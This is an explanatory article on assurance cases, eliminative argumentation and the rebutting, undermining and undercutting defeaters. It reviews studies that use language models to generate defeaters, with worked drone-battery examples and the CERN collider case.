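# Using language models to generate defeaters for assurance cases

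## Assurance cases, eliminative argumentation and the three kinds of defeater

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Engineers write one for a nuclear plant, a railway signalling system or a self-driving car, and regulators or independent assessors read it before the system goes into service. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt one of the case's claims, inferences or pieces of evidence. Experts mostly find defeaters by reading and discussing the case, which takes a long time and misses some of them. Since 2023, researchers have also been asking language models to propose defeaters. The usefulness of these proposals depends on what a defeater is supposed to do to an argument.

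### The parts of a case and the people who write it

Modern assurance cases go back to a series of major accidents, among them the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Afterwards, operators came under pressure to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, traces today's notations to the late 1990s, when Tim Kelly, and separately Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, began to lay out safety arguments as boxes and arrows.

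The top box holds a claim about the whole system, such as that it is acceptably safe. Narrower claims sit below it, and the evidence is at the bottom, such as test results, design reviews and operating logs. An inference rule of the form "if these things hold, then that holds" joins each level to the one above. Writers often leave the rule unstated because the step looks obvious to them. Real cases get large. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues count 509 nodes in the published case for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator.

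The organisation that builds or runs the system normally prepares the assurance case. The law sometimes requires one. Canada's nuclear regulator must accept a safety case before it licenses a plant, and British law requires one for offshore oil and gas platforms. Carmakers in North America face no such law, but their customers expect them to meet standards that call for a case. Commercial aviation mostly relies on very strict development processes instead of assurance cases.

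People who write assurance cases tend to believe already that the system is safe, and they want it approved. Reviewers worry about confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence that supports a belief and overlooking evidence that does not. The standard example is the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that had a safety case but crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing everyone on board. According to the accident investigation, which Diemert quotes, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

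A conventional assurance case lists reasons to believe its claims, and even a careful, honest author can overlook the flaw that matters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, think the best defence is vigorous, sceptical debate. They also want engineers to record parts of that debate in the case as defeaters, so that later reviewers can see which objections were raised and how they were handled.

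### Confidence through the removal of doubts

The idea has two roots in philosophy. One is the study of defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion even when the reasoning contained no logical error. John Pollock, who did much of the early work on it, distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives grounds for thinking the conclusion false, while an undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reasons and the conclusion.

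John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this to safety engineering, first in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) and a year later in *Eliminative Induction*. They treat attacks on the evidence as a separate kind of defeater, the undermining defeater. They illustrate the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false and the argument is undermined. If Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a chick, the premise is true but the conclusion is in doubt, so the chick's age is an undercutting defeater.

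The other, much older root is what philosophers call eliminative induction. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. Goodenough and colleagues base their account of confidence on this procedure. In their view, people should have confidence in a claim only to the extent that they have identified reasons to doubt it and then removed them. They also count the removed doubts as a rough measure of confidence. In slides from 2015, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

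On the eliminative view, a successful test counts as evidence only once somebody can name the doubt that it removes, which many engineers will find odd. A thousand flights without an accident count only because they rule out the faults that would have shown up in that many flights.

The three authors set out the full method, called eliminative argumentation (EA), in a 2015 report. Shahandashti and colleagues list its elements as claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and strategies. A strategy is a note on how the author has split a claim into parts. An author may add context to any of these elements. Diemert gives a slightly different history, in which strategies were added to EA later, from similar notations, but this difference does not affect the logic.

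The wording follows fixed conventions. A claim is a plain statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a noun phrase followed by what it shows, as in "test log showing no failures". Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining defeaters begin with "But", so each reads as a continuation of the box it attacks.

### One claim about a drone's battery

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, work with a case for a small drone, or sUAS (small uncrewed aircraft system). One of its claims is "The sUAS has enough battery charge to complete its mission." Suppose that the operator supports this claim with a reading from the battery monitor before take-off. A minimal EA argument, with one defeater of each kind, could then look like this:

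| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Claim | The sUAS has enough battery charge to complete its mission. |
| E1 | Evidence | Monitor reading before take-off, showing 80% charge |
| IR1 | Inference rule from E1 to C1 | If the battery holds 80% charge before take-off, the sUAS has enough charge to complete its mission. |
| R1 | Rebutting defeater, against C1 | Unless a failed onboard component drains the battery before the mission ends |
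| UM1 | Undermining defeater, against E1 | But the battery monitor is out of calibration |
| UC1 | Undercutting defeater, against IR1 | Unless the 80% figure holds only for mild weather and the mission takes place in freezing cold |

The kinds can be told apart by supposing that a defeater is true and seeing what remains of the argument. If a failed component drains the battery, C1 is false and the drone comes down early, whatever the monitor read. If the monitor is out of calibration, the battery may be full or half empty, and the operator has no trustworthy reading. In the cold-weather case, the reading is accurate and the battery does hold 80%. The drone may still get home, but there is no longer a reason to think that 80% is enough.

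Gohar and Lutz word the calibration doubt as "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate" and attach it directly to the claim. This is not a mistake, because their study deliberately leaves notation aside. In strict EA terms, however, the doubt belongs with the evidence, because a badly calibrated monitor does not make C1 false. The distinction matters because an engineer answers R1 by checking the drone's electronics and UM1 by checking the monitor.

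UM1 is the easiest of the three to remove. The analyst adds claim C2 beneath it, "The battery monitor is in calibration." If C2 is true, then UM1 is false by definition. The inference rule is therefore a tautology that nobody can undercut, and EA closes it with a terminator labelled "Is OK". C2 still needs evidence. Let E2 be a workshop record from the day before the flight, showing that the monitor agreed with a reference meter.

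E2 can be doubted in turn with the defeater "But the record may belong to a different monitor". The analyst compares the serial numbers, finds that they match, and closes that doubt with the notation's other terminator, "Assumed OK", which signals that a defeater needs no further argument or evidence. A reviewer could still ask who checked the reference meter. Goodenough and colleagues concede that, in principle, doubts never run out. In practice, they write, the analyst stops when no further doubt is credible. The analyst has to make that judgement, which can then be recorded in the notation.

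With UM1 gone, the reading in E1 counts again. C1 is still not safe, because R1 and UC1 stand.

### Defeaters that stay in the case

R1 may be open because nobody has addressed it yet. In the version of EA that Diemert uses, the analyst marks such a line of argument as undeveloped (UND), and "OK" replaces the two older terminators.

UC1 is harder to resolve. If the operator has no flight data from freezing weather and no time to collect any, it could fit a larger battery or narrow C1 to missions in mild weather. If it does neither, UC1 stays in the case as a residual doubt, a defeater that the authors have not removed and knowingly leave in place. Diemert's notation marks it RES. The people who decide on deployment can then see the doubt and consider whether to fly anyway.

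Goodenough and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own example, the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the key markings are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a set of logs with no user errors. They leave two undercutting defeaters unresolved: the people who tried the keypad may have been unusual users, or may have used it in unusual conditions. These possibilities weaken the inference from the logs to the claim without showing that the markings are ambiguous.

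Residual doubts are common in real projects, according to Diemert, who prepares assurance cases professionally for a firm that also sells software for managing them. Doubts remain because budgets and schedules run out and because some things are unknown. Diemert reports that in at least one project, doubts raised while writing the case delayed the deployment of high-risk infrastructure. This is one practitioner's recollection and doesn't show how often such delays happen, but it suggests that decision makers sometimes act on the doubts recorded in a case.

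### Assurance 2.0 and the positive argument

A wholly eliminative argument for the drone would start from the opposite of C1, that the sUAS does not have enough charge. The analyst lists every way this could happen, refutes each one, and concludes that the charge is sufficient. If the list omits one way of running out of charge, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the analyst refuted all the others. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this by including the possibility of an incomplete list as an undercutting defeater in their keypad example.

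In Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and judging cases with its own software, Bloomfield and colleagues prefer instead to support claims with a positive argument and use defeaters to challenge it. For C1, the argument might consist of claims about the charge at take-off, the power that the planned route consumes and the reserve for detours, together with a written justification of why these add up to "enough". A defeater can challenge any node in the argument, and it can start out as vague as a feeling that something is missing.

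Until someone investigates a defeater, even a vague one, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top of the case. If the engineers find that the doubt is justified, they sustain the defeater and must repair the argument or the drone itself, unless the flaw is slight enough to accept as a residual risk. If they show that the doubt is unfounded, they refute the defeater. It then no longer affects the reasoning, though the software can keep it as commentary for the next reviewer with the same doubt.

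In their example, the positive case for an electrician's new light covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring. Someone objects that this is not enough, because a light that works today may fail next week, so the case is extended to cover the future as well. The objection improves the proof without becoming part of it, and is then no longer active. The goal, which its proponents call indefeasibility, is a finished case with no active defeaters and no overlooked doubt that could change the verdict.

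The two approaches overlap, because Assurance 2.0 can also express an eliminative argument. To do this, an author attaches what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, which states the negation of a claim, so refuting it proves the claim. Refuting an ordinary defeater, which they call exploratory, does not prove the claim. For example, refuting UM1 would leave C1 exactly as strong as the positive argument had already made it.

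Diemert describes the disagreement as one about how removing a defeater affects belief in a claim. On an eliminative reading, removing a defeater adds to that belief, and at the limit a claim could reach full belief with no direct support. On what Diemert calls the deductive reading, removal only restores the belief that the defeater had taken away. The difference matters when a language model supplies the defeaters. A model can produce dozens of objections to the drone's battery that an engineer could dismiss in a minute each. The engineer has to review them on either reading, but it would be strange if dismissing them made the battery claim much more credible, so the deductive reading seems safer here.

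People also disagree about whether the final assessors should see the defeaters. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Some assessors, however, want to know that the developers considered the contrary view. The software lets users show or hide the defeaters.

With both methods, people have to find the defeaters themselves. EA specifies where an analyst should look (at every claim, piece of evidence and rule) and how to record what they find. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search to separate work and compare it to hazard analysis, in which engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a system. Gohar and Lutz point out that finding defeaters is laborious and depends on people's experience and creativity.

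### Language models and three measures

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives it, called the prompt. Here, the prompt usually contains part of an assurance case and an instruction, such as to act as a safety analyst and find defeaters. A generated defeater is one that the model outputs in response.

Researchers often judge generated defeaters against a reference list of defeaters that human experts wrote for the same case. Recall is the share of the reference list that the model found. Precision is the share of the generated defeaters that are valid, meaning that people who know the system accept them as reasonable doubts or real errors in the argument.

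Suppose experts wrote 20 defeaters for the drone's assurance case and the model proposes 40. Fifteen of the 40 each match a different defeater on the experts' list, so recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Engineers accept those 15 and nine others, so precision is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The nine others are novel defeaters, which are valid but missing from the experts' list. A researcher who counted only matches as correct would treat these nine as errors and put precision at 15 out of 40, or about 38%.

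Validity is a matter of opinion to some degree, so careful studies have two people rate the same defeaters separately and report how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both say "valid" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share that chance alone would produce, the formula is

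κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two engineers rate the 40 drone defeaters, each calls 24 of them valid, and they agree on 34. Observed agreement is 0.85. By chance, they would both say "valid" 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time and both say "invalid" 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters who overlook the same problems can still have a very high kappa.

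## How a language model is asked for defeaters

An engineer who wants defeaters from a language model first chooses how much of the assurance case to give it. A large case has hundreds of nodes, and early designs sent the model a small piece at a time, sometimes a single claim. Most cases are diagrams, so someone has to turn the chosen piece into text. The prompt combines this text with instructions and, in some designs, definitions of the kinds of defeater, a worked example or a description of the system. A program or a person then splits the reply into separate defeaters and identifies the node each one attacks. People who know the system reject the poor defeaters and add the rest to the case, each as a doubt to remove or to leave as residual.

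The designs differ mostly in the steps before the model replies, and these steps largely determine which kinds of defeater it can produce. The table applies three designs to the drone's battery argument: CoDefeater, by Gohar, Lutz and two colleagues; a method by Shahandashti, Belle and others at York University in Toronto; and AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation (AI-EA), from a group around the University of Toronto. The battery claim comes from the CoDefeater paper. The rest of the table is an illustration, and no model wrote the replies.

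| Design | Input about the drone | Reply (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| CoDefeater | The sUAS has enough battery charge to complete its mission. | Unless a headwind makes the flight longer than planned. Unless the battery monitor is inaccurate. |
| York | `C1(The sUAS has enough battery charge to complete its mission)` `IR1(If the battery holds 80% charge before take-off, the sUAS has enough charge to complete its mission, C1)` `E1(Monitor reading before take-off showing 80% charge, IR1)` | `R1(Unless a failed component drains the battery, C1)` `UM1(But the battery monitor is out of calibration, E1)` `UC1(Unless the 80% figure holds only for mild weather, IR1)` |
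| AI-EA | The claim and its support, with a note that the drone will search a lake for 25 minutes in January | What: the argument treats 80% charge as enough at any temperature. Where: IR1. Why: a cold battery delivers less energy, so the drone could come down in the lake. |

### A claim on its own

CoDefeater needs the least preparation. Its prompt contains only an instruction to take on a role and one claim in ordinary English. The prompt is "zero-shot", meaning that it includes no worked example, and it gives no information about the system or the rest of the case. CoDefeater also works with any notation, and Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs as Judges* that it was the only published approach to generating defeaters that did. For example, an engineer whose case is in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used kind of diagram, can copy a sentence out of a box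 and paste it into the prompt.

The headwind in the table is a good objection that directly rebuts the claim. The doubt about the battery monitor rests on a guess, because the prompt includes no monitor reading. Most drones have a monitor, but the doubt would be irrelevant if the operator had relied on a workshop discharge test instead. The model also can't generate the objection that 80% may be too little in freezing weather, because the prompt doesn't include that figure. It could still list cold weather, but only as another way for the claim to be false.

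This limit comes from the input, so a newer model doesn't remove it. An undermining defeater has to be about particular evidence, and an undercutting defeater has to be about a particular step from evidence to claim. A stronger model would still have to guess at the evidence and the step, although its guesses would be better.

*ArgGYM* (2026), a test of how well models reason about artificial arguments, makes the same requirement explicit. Its prompts list the premises and name each defeasible rule. The model must report where an argument fails by naming the premise for an undermining attack, the rule for an undercutting attack and the conclusion for a rebuttal. Without the premises and rules, the model could name only conclusions. Models in this test diagnose attacks that are already in the text, so a good score would not show that they can think of new ones.

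Defeaters generated from a bare claim also tend to look like entries in a hazard analysis. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA, six of which proposed generating defeaters. They noted that published examples of defeaters are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and asked whether searching for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis or merely replaces it. This question applies especially to CoDefeater, which can request little besides ways the claim could be false. For example, a drone maker's hazard analysis should already include a component that drains the battery.

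### The argument as text

In the York method, the model also receives the structure of the argument. The researchers write each element as a predicate, here a line with a label, the element's wording and the labels of the elements it connects to. A rebutting defeater has the form `R#({{TEXT}}, C#)`, where # is a number and `{{TEXT}}` is the wording. Undermining defeaters have the form `UM#({{TEXT}}, E#)` and undercutting ones `UC#({{TEXT}}, IR#)`.

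The instructions are much longer than CoDefeater's. They list the elements and terminators of eliminative argumentation (EA), explain the predicate form and define each kind of defeater, including whether it begins with "Unless" or "But". Shahandashti and colleagues then ask the model to go through the elements one at a time, decide whether each can have a defeater, classify any it finds and reply in the same form as the input. Asking for intermediate steps like this is called chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers expected the explicit rules to produce fewer wrong or repetitive answers than relying on what the model learned about the notation in training.

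One study tested GPT-4 Turbo with four versions of the prompt, which included a worked example, a description of the system, both, or neither. The worked example consists of one claim, that a light turns on, and one defeater, "Unless the bulb is defective". The descriptions came from the papers that had published the assurance cases. Adding a description did not reliably improve the results.

Because the reply is in predicate form, a short program can read it. Each line gives the defeater's type, wording and target, so the program can place the defeater in the diagram and flag an undermining defeater that the model has mistakenly attached to a claim. The York researchers translated each diagram into predicates by hand. They listed this as a weakness of their study because it can introduce errors, and planned to automate it.

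However, the instructions can cover more types of defeater than the input allows. The researchers' published sample input, from the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, consists of one claim, that a signal will arrive in less than 100 microseconds, and one inference rule. It includes no evidence, so the model has nothing to undermine, even though its instructions define undermining defeaters at length.

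The inference rule in that sample also has a problem. An undercutting defeater attacks a rule of the form "if P, then Q", but the rule in the input begins "Argue over a set of foreseeable failure modes". This is what EA calls a strategy, and it has no if-then form. The model would have to work out the missing inference before it could attack it. For this fragment, the York input is closer to CoDefeater's input, a single claim, than the notation suggests.

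To prepare for the study, the group quizzed GPT-4 Turbo on EA and judged its command of the notation excellent. Graydon and Lehman found such quizzes in four of the works they surveyed and were unimpressed, because the answers are in manuals available online. A model may correctly answer that undermining defeaters begin with "But" and still omit the defeater that a battery monitor could be wrong.

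### What, where and why

In 2023, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed AI-EA, in which a model would suggest defeaters that engineers had missed, but the paper did not include a working system. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) built one in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* and tried it on two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider. The cruise control case had 317 nodes, according to Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*.

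An AI-EA defeater has three parts: what the flaw is, where it lies in the case and why it matters. In one real output for the collider, the "what" is the argument's total reliance on the beam loss monitors to detect a dangerous loss of particles. The "where" is "CHILD CLAIM 9". The "why" is that the argument assumes the monitors will give timely warnings, so a fault in them could make the whole system fail. The label "CHILD CLAIM 9" suggests that the model had received a numbered list of claims supporting a higher one. Such a list is enough to consider whether the argument depends too heavily on one claim.

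Viger (2025), in slides also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, shows why the parts are useful with two sample defeaters for a cruise control case. The first is that the case might have an unconsidered factor. This is probably true of every assurance case, so an engineer can do nothing with it. The second is that the case ignores wrong inputs from sensors, so the test objectives behind claim C3150 may be incomplete. An engineer can look up C3150 and check the tests.

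A model may not give a location even when asked for one. Another real output for the cruise control raises a doubt about a "black box" radar and machine learning system. It gives the location as "reliance on a system whose internal functioning is not analyzed", which repeats the doubt without naming a claim. Rohlinger and colleagues report a score of zero for the location and the top score for the "why", which is that engineers may be unable to predict failures in a system they don't understand. An engineer could still use this defeater, but would first have to work out which claim it applies to.

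AI-EA also uses three prompting strategies: background information about the system, generic doubts and context-specific challenges. For the drone, the background might be the note about the lake in January. A generic doubt would fit almost any argument, for example that an instrument may give false readings, which here becomes a doubt about the battery monitor. A context-specific challenge combines details of this mission, as the illustration in the table does with the 80% figure and the cold. Such a challenge depends on the background, because a model is unlikely to bring up a winter landing in water if the prompt doesn't mention the lake.

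A language model has the most competition from other methods when it raises generic doubts. Graydon and Lehman point out that if models have absorbed common patterns of defeaters, somebody could write those patterns down as a checklist for engineers. A checklist takes almost no effort to use and won't introduce made-up details about the system, such as a sensor that doesn't exist. A fair test of asking a model for generic doubts would therefore compare it with an engineer who has such a checklist, since outperforming an unaided engineer is easier.

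### Engineers review the reply

Once the program has separated the defeaters, engineers have to decide which ones to accept. Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of a language model because a generated defeater only raises a question for the engineers to consider. The slides contrast this with asking a model whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model replies that it is, because of the infrared sensors, and the engineer later realises that the car has none. This invented answer creates false confidence. In Viger's view, the false doubt created by an invented defeater leads to too much caution but doesn't threaten safety.

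This is convincing for a single defeater but less so for a long list, because a team has limited time, and examining imaginary infrared sensors leaves less of it for the brakes. A team may also look less hard for its own defeaters after seeing forty from a model. Graydon and Lehman argue that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work oneself, and that nobody knows how well people supervise one. They add that automation may tempt people to take shortcuts in the thinking, which they regard as the hard part, and call for experiments on human performance.

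The engineers who accept a defeater still have to record it properly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. All four people who wrote the CoDefeater paper also worked on the cards. A card has fields for the defeater's identifier, version, date and status, followed by sections headed what, why, who, when, where and how. For the drone's calibration doubt, part of a card could look like this (again an illustration):

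| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected node | E1, monitor reading before take-off |
| Source | Language model, with its name, version and prompt |
| Reviewer's background | Battery engineering |
| Rationale | If the monitor reads high, the battery may hold less than 80% |
| Status | Mitigated, by the workshop's calibration record |
| Residual risk | Nobody has checked the workshop's reference meter |

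The source of a defeater matters because different methods miss different things. Gohar and colleagues want the card to disclose any automated tool, so that an auditor can allow for its likely gaps, such as gaps from a model's training data. They also want teams to keep the reasons for dismissing a defeater. If a model proposes the same calibration doubt after the next software update, the reviewer can check whether the old reason still holds.

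The cards should also expose vague defeaters. The team found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". A person who must fill in a trigger, an affected component and a severity has to work out what "doesn't work" would mean, and may discover that the defeater has no content. This check is useful for generated defeaters, but slow. One of the team's cards for a drone fills most of a page, and a model can produce dozens of defeaters in the time an engineer takes to complete one card. It makes more sense to reject the obvious failures first and write full cards for the rest.

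Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on two systems and published twelve more as examples, but have not yet studied how engineers use them in practice. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team picks defeaters to make its case look robust. A language model makes this easier, because a team could ask for fifty objections, answer only the thirty easiest and present them as evidence of tough scrutiny.

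### Whole cases, newer models and several agents

A case of 500 nodes, at 25 words a node, is about 12,500 words. Current models easily accept that much in one prompt, so length is no longer a good reason to send a case in pieces. Yu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier York method, gave models the complete text of GSN cases and asked for a review. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all much less capable than today's models.

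The models' reviews follow the four criteria of the GSN standard, which run from understanding the argument to criticising it. The search for defeaters belongs to the last criterion, the most demanding according to the standard. For each defeater, the model fills in a predicate with a number, the wording and the label of the element under attack. Some prompts also include a worked example, consisting of a whole assurance case with a human-written review. The researchers preferred DeepSeek-R1's reviews, followed by GPT-4.1's, but they were judging all four criteria, not defeaters in particular. They also found some of the models' reviews too generic to be of much use to developers.

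A model that receives the whole case can look for doubts that it could not find from one branch at a time. Suppose that one branch of the drone's case uses the battery monitor to show that there is enough charge at take-off, and another uses the same monitor to trigger an emergency landing. Each branch may look sound on its own, but a monitor that reads too high would both permit the flight and delay the landing. One disadvantage of the newer design is that GSN's extension for recording challenges has only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, so a doubt about evidence has to be recorded as one of those two types.

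An assurance case also refers to external documents. With retrieval-augmented generation, software searches these documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. For the drone, it might find the battery maker's data on cold-weather performance. Shahandashti and colleagues suggested trying retrieval next, but the 2025 design still relies on text researchers put in the prompt by hand.

Research that uses several agents mostly addresses related problems. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), instances of OpenAI's o4-mini debate by choosing moves from a list. The rebutting moves include giving a counterexample and claiming that the opponent's own evidence better supports a different conclusion. The undercutting moves include challenging one step of the reasoning and accusing the opponent of circularity. Many of the moves concern ethics and would not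 help with a drone's assurance case, but others carry over easily. For example, looking for a different conclusion from the same evidence might produce the defeater that a monitor that has shown exactly 80% all morning may be stuck.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives language models the role of the experts in a Delphi panel, a procedure for collecting and refining expert judgements. The panel estimates the probabilities of events, and the search for defeaters is separate. Neither design shows whether several models would find more good defeaters in an assurance case than one model given the same prompt several times.

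### Defeater generation in working tools

*SmartGSN* (2024), an online tool from the York researchers and their collaborators, uses language models to create assurance cases from reusable templates. Its listed features do not include generating defeaters, although the paper cites CoDefeater, AI-EA and the York method as related work.

AI-EA has got further, because Critical Systems Labs, a Vancouver company, has built defeater generation into Socrates, its commercial editor for assurance cases. The company's brochure lists it as a standard feature, alongside support for EA, GSN and other notations, and recommends it for business and financial decisions as well as safety. Two of the seven people who wrote the 2024 AI-EA paper, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, work for Critical Systems Labs, so the company has had close access to the research and has a commercial interest in its success.

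The brochure promises less bias and stronger decisions but gives no measurements. It also doesn't identify the language model or the prompts, so a customer cannot tell from it how closely the product follows the design the researchers tested. The company offers to install Socrates behind a customer's firewall, which would matter to the owner of a nuclear plant, but such a customer would want to ask whether the language model runs there too.

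The research version is easier to inspect because Viger and colleagues published all 171 defeaters from their evaluation, their assessments of those defeaters, and the software that produced them. Engineers can change the prompts and run the software on their own assurance cases.

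## Comparisons with defeaters that experts had already written

One easy way to test a generator of defeaters is to take an assurance case for which experts have already written defeaters, hide those defeaters from the model, and count how many it reproduces. This requires a public case with a good list of expert defeaters. Such cases are rare because companies keep theirs confidential, so most of the studies have used the same one, the case for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

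### The collider case and its 105 defeaters

The collider sends two particle beams in opposite directions around a ring 27 kilometres long. A stray beam can damage the machine; Viger, Joyce and colleagues, in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (2025), compare the power of a single beam to that of an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. About 4,000 monitors around the ring watch for lost particles. While conditions are good, an interlock system passes on a signal called the beam permit. If the permit disappears, magnets steer the beams out of the ring and into a large block of graphite. The top claim of the case is that this system protects the collider against damage from lost beam.

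Three engineers at Critical Systems Labs, which makes the Socrates editor, and a PhD student at the University of Toronto wrote the case in about three months. The company had audited parts of the protection system for CERN between 2009 and 2012, but the case is based on public documents. Each writer covered one subsystem, and the four met twice a week to look for dependencies between branches. Five more engineers then spent two weeks reviewing the case.

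The finished case has 506 nodes by its authors' count (the York researchers give 509 for the same case), and 105 of them are defeaters. Building it took 91.9 workdays, which included learning how the system works, writing claims and finding evidence to answer the defeaters. A model that only proposes defeaters would save at most part of this work.

Before showing the case to CERN, the authors sorted their defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then checked the sorting, edited the case directly, and moved 27 defeaters to a different category.

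| Category | Meaning | Authors' count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Nothing mitigates the risk | 9 | 7 |
| Not explored | The documents do not discuss the scenario | 6 | 3 |
| Some understanding | The documents address the risk without detailing it | 24 | 14 |
| Understood | The documents detail the defeater, but its mitigation is not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Well understood | The documents detail both the defeater and its mitigation | 13 | 23 |
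| Not relevant | The doubt is not a significant risk | 3 | 1 |

CERN's experts accepted all 102 defeaters that Viger and colleagues had considered relevant, giving a reported precision of 1. The experts also decided that two of the three dismissed defeaters were relevant, turned three claims into defeaters, and added a new defeater about the monitoring system failing to process the beam's energy correctly. The authors count these six as misses, which gives a recall of 102 / (102 + 6), or 0.94.

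Two of the six were already in the case, but the authors had misjudged them. Counting those two, the case contained 104 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 96%. Both figures are generous because the CERN experts commented on a finished case and did not search for doubts from scratch. The calculation also leaves out any doubt that neither team thought of. The authors expect lower scores for less mature and less well documented systems.

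The source of the defeaters matters more for a test of language models. They came from documents in which CERN's engineers explain how they dealt with known problems. After the review, 94 of the 104 relevant defeaters concern risks that the documents already address (the paper's total of 95 is an addition error). The other ten are closest to what engineers want from a language model, because they raise real doubts that the designers' own papers leave open. A model could miss all ten and still find 90% of the list, and neither of the two replication studies below reports its results for those ten separately.

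### What GPT-3.5 found and missed

Gohar and Lutz gave 61 claims from the collider case to GPT-3.5, one at a time, and used 103 of the defeaters as the reference list. They also used a smaller case of their own, with six claims about the drone's battery and 20 defeaters that a team member who knew the field had written independently. Two of the researchers compared the model's replies with the lists, looking for complete matches, partial matches and misses.

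In both cases, GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the experts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. Across the two lists, it missed 17 of 123 defeaters, or about 14%. The researchers were surprised that it did this with its first reply to each claim and no information about either system.

Recall is somewhere between 50% and 67% if only complete matches count, and above 85% if partial matches count too. The paper gives an example of a partial match but no rule for how close a match has to be. Suppose the expert's defeater is that the drone's battery monitor is out of calibration, and the model's is that a sensor could fail. A lenient coder might call that a partial match, but an engineer who followed up the model's defeater would check whether the monitor works and might never check whether it reads correctly.

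The two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is high. When one saw a complete match and the other a partial one, they cautiously recorded a partial match. However, both belonged to the team proposing the tool. The paper describes the kappa calculation after it describes the meeting where the coders settled their final codes. If they calculated kappa from those codes, the figure overstates how well they agreed when working separately.

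Gohar and Lutz reviewed the 17 missed defeaters and noticed that the model had trouble generating doubts about an assumption inside the claim. One collider claim is, in effect, that the interlock controllers will call for a beam dump only if they detect the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The expert's defeater questions whether this is the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal from another source could make the permit seem present when it is gone. GPT-3.5 generated no defeater about the choice of signal. Some of the other missed defeaters required knowledge of the system that the prompt did not supply.

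This weakness could be more serious than a 14% miss rate suggests. Engineers already have methods for listing the ways a component can break, and they are more likely to need help noticing an assumption that everyone on the project shares. The paper doesn't report how many of the 17 were of this type, so the size of the problem is unclear.

For the drone, the researchers kept asking the model for more defeaters, to see whether it could go beyond the list. They judged five of the additions novel and feasible:

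- a failed onboard component drains the battery
- an emergency elsewhere forces the drone to fly for longer
- the drone misses a waypoint and the pilot has to go back
- repeated attempts to recover a lost GPS signal use up power
- the drone has to keep dodging something, such as attacking birds

The researchers liked the last defeater best, because birds attack drones fairly often and the expert had not thought of it. Five additions to a list of 20 would be useful to a real project. But the study did not compare the model with a person who was also asked to add more, and an engineer might have produced five more in another hour.

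The paper doesn't report how many defeaters the model generated in total, so the model's precision is unknown. The paper mentions that some of the output was redundant or far-fetched, but not how much. Suppose the model matched 18 of the 20 battery defeaters and the five novel ones bring the number of valid defeaters to 23. Precision would be 77% if the model generated 30 defeaters altogether, a list an engineer could read quickly, but only 15% if it generated 150.

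The missing total also affects how to interpret the recall. The model was prompted for all the unique defeaters for each claim, with no limit. The collider list averages fewer than two defeaters per claim, so a model that generated ten for every claim would have had many chances to come close to each one.

### A quiz on the notation

Before testing GPT-4 Turbo on real cases, the York group checked how well it could answer 22 questions about eliminative argumentation (EA) (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*). Eight questions were about the structure of the notation, seven were about how to word its elements, and seven were requests for sample elements. Two researchers rated every answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which the group compared to an A at university.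 The model did best on structure, with an average of 1.125, and worst on wording, with 1.78.

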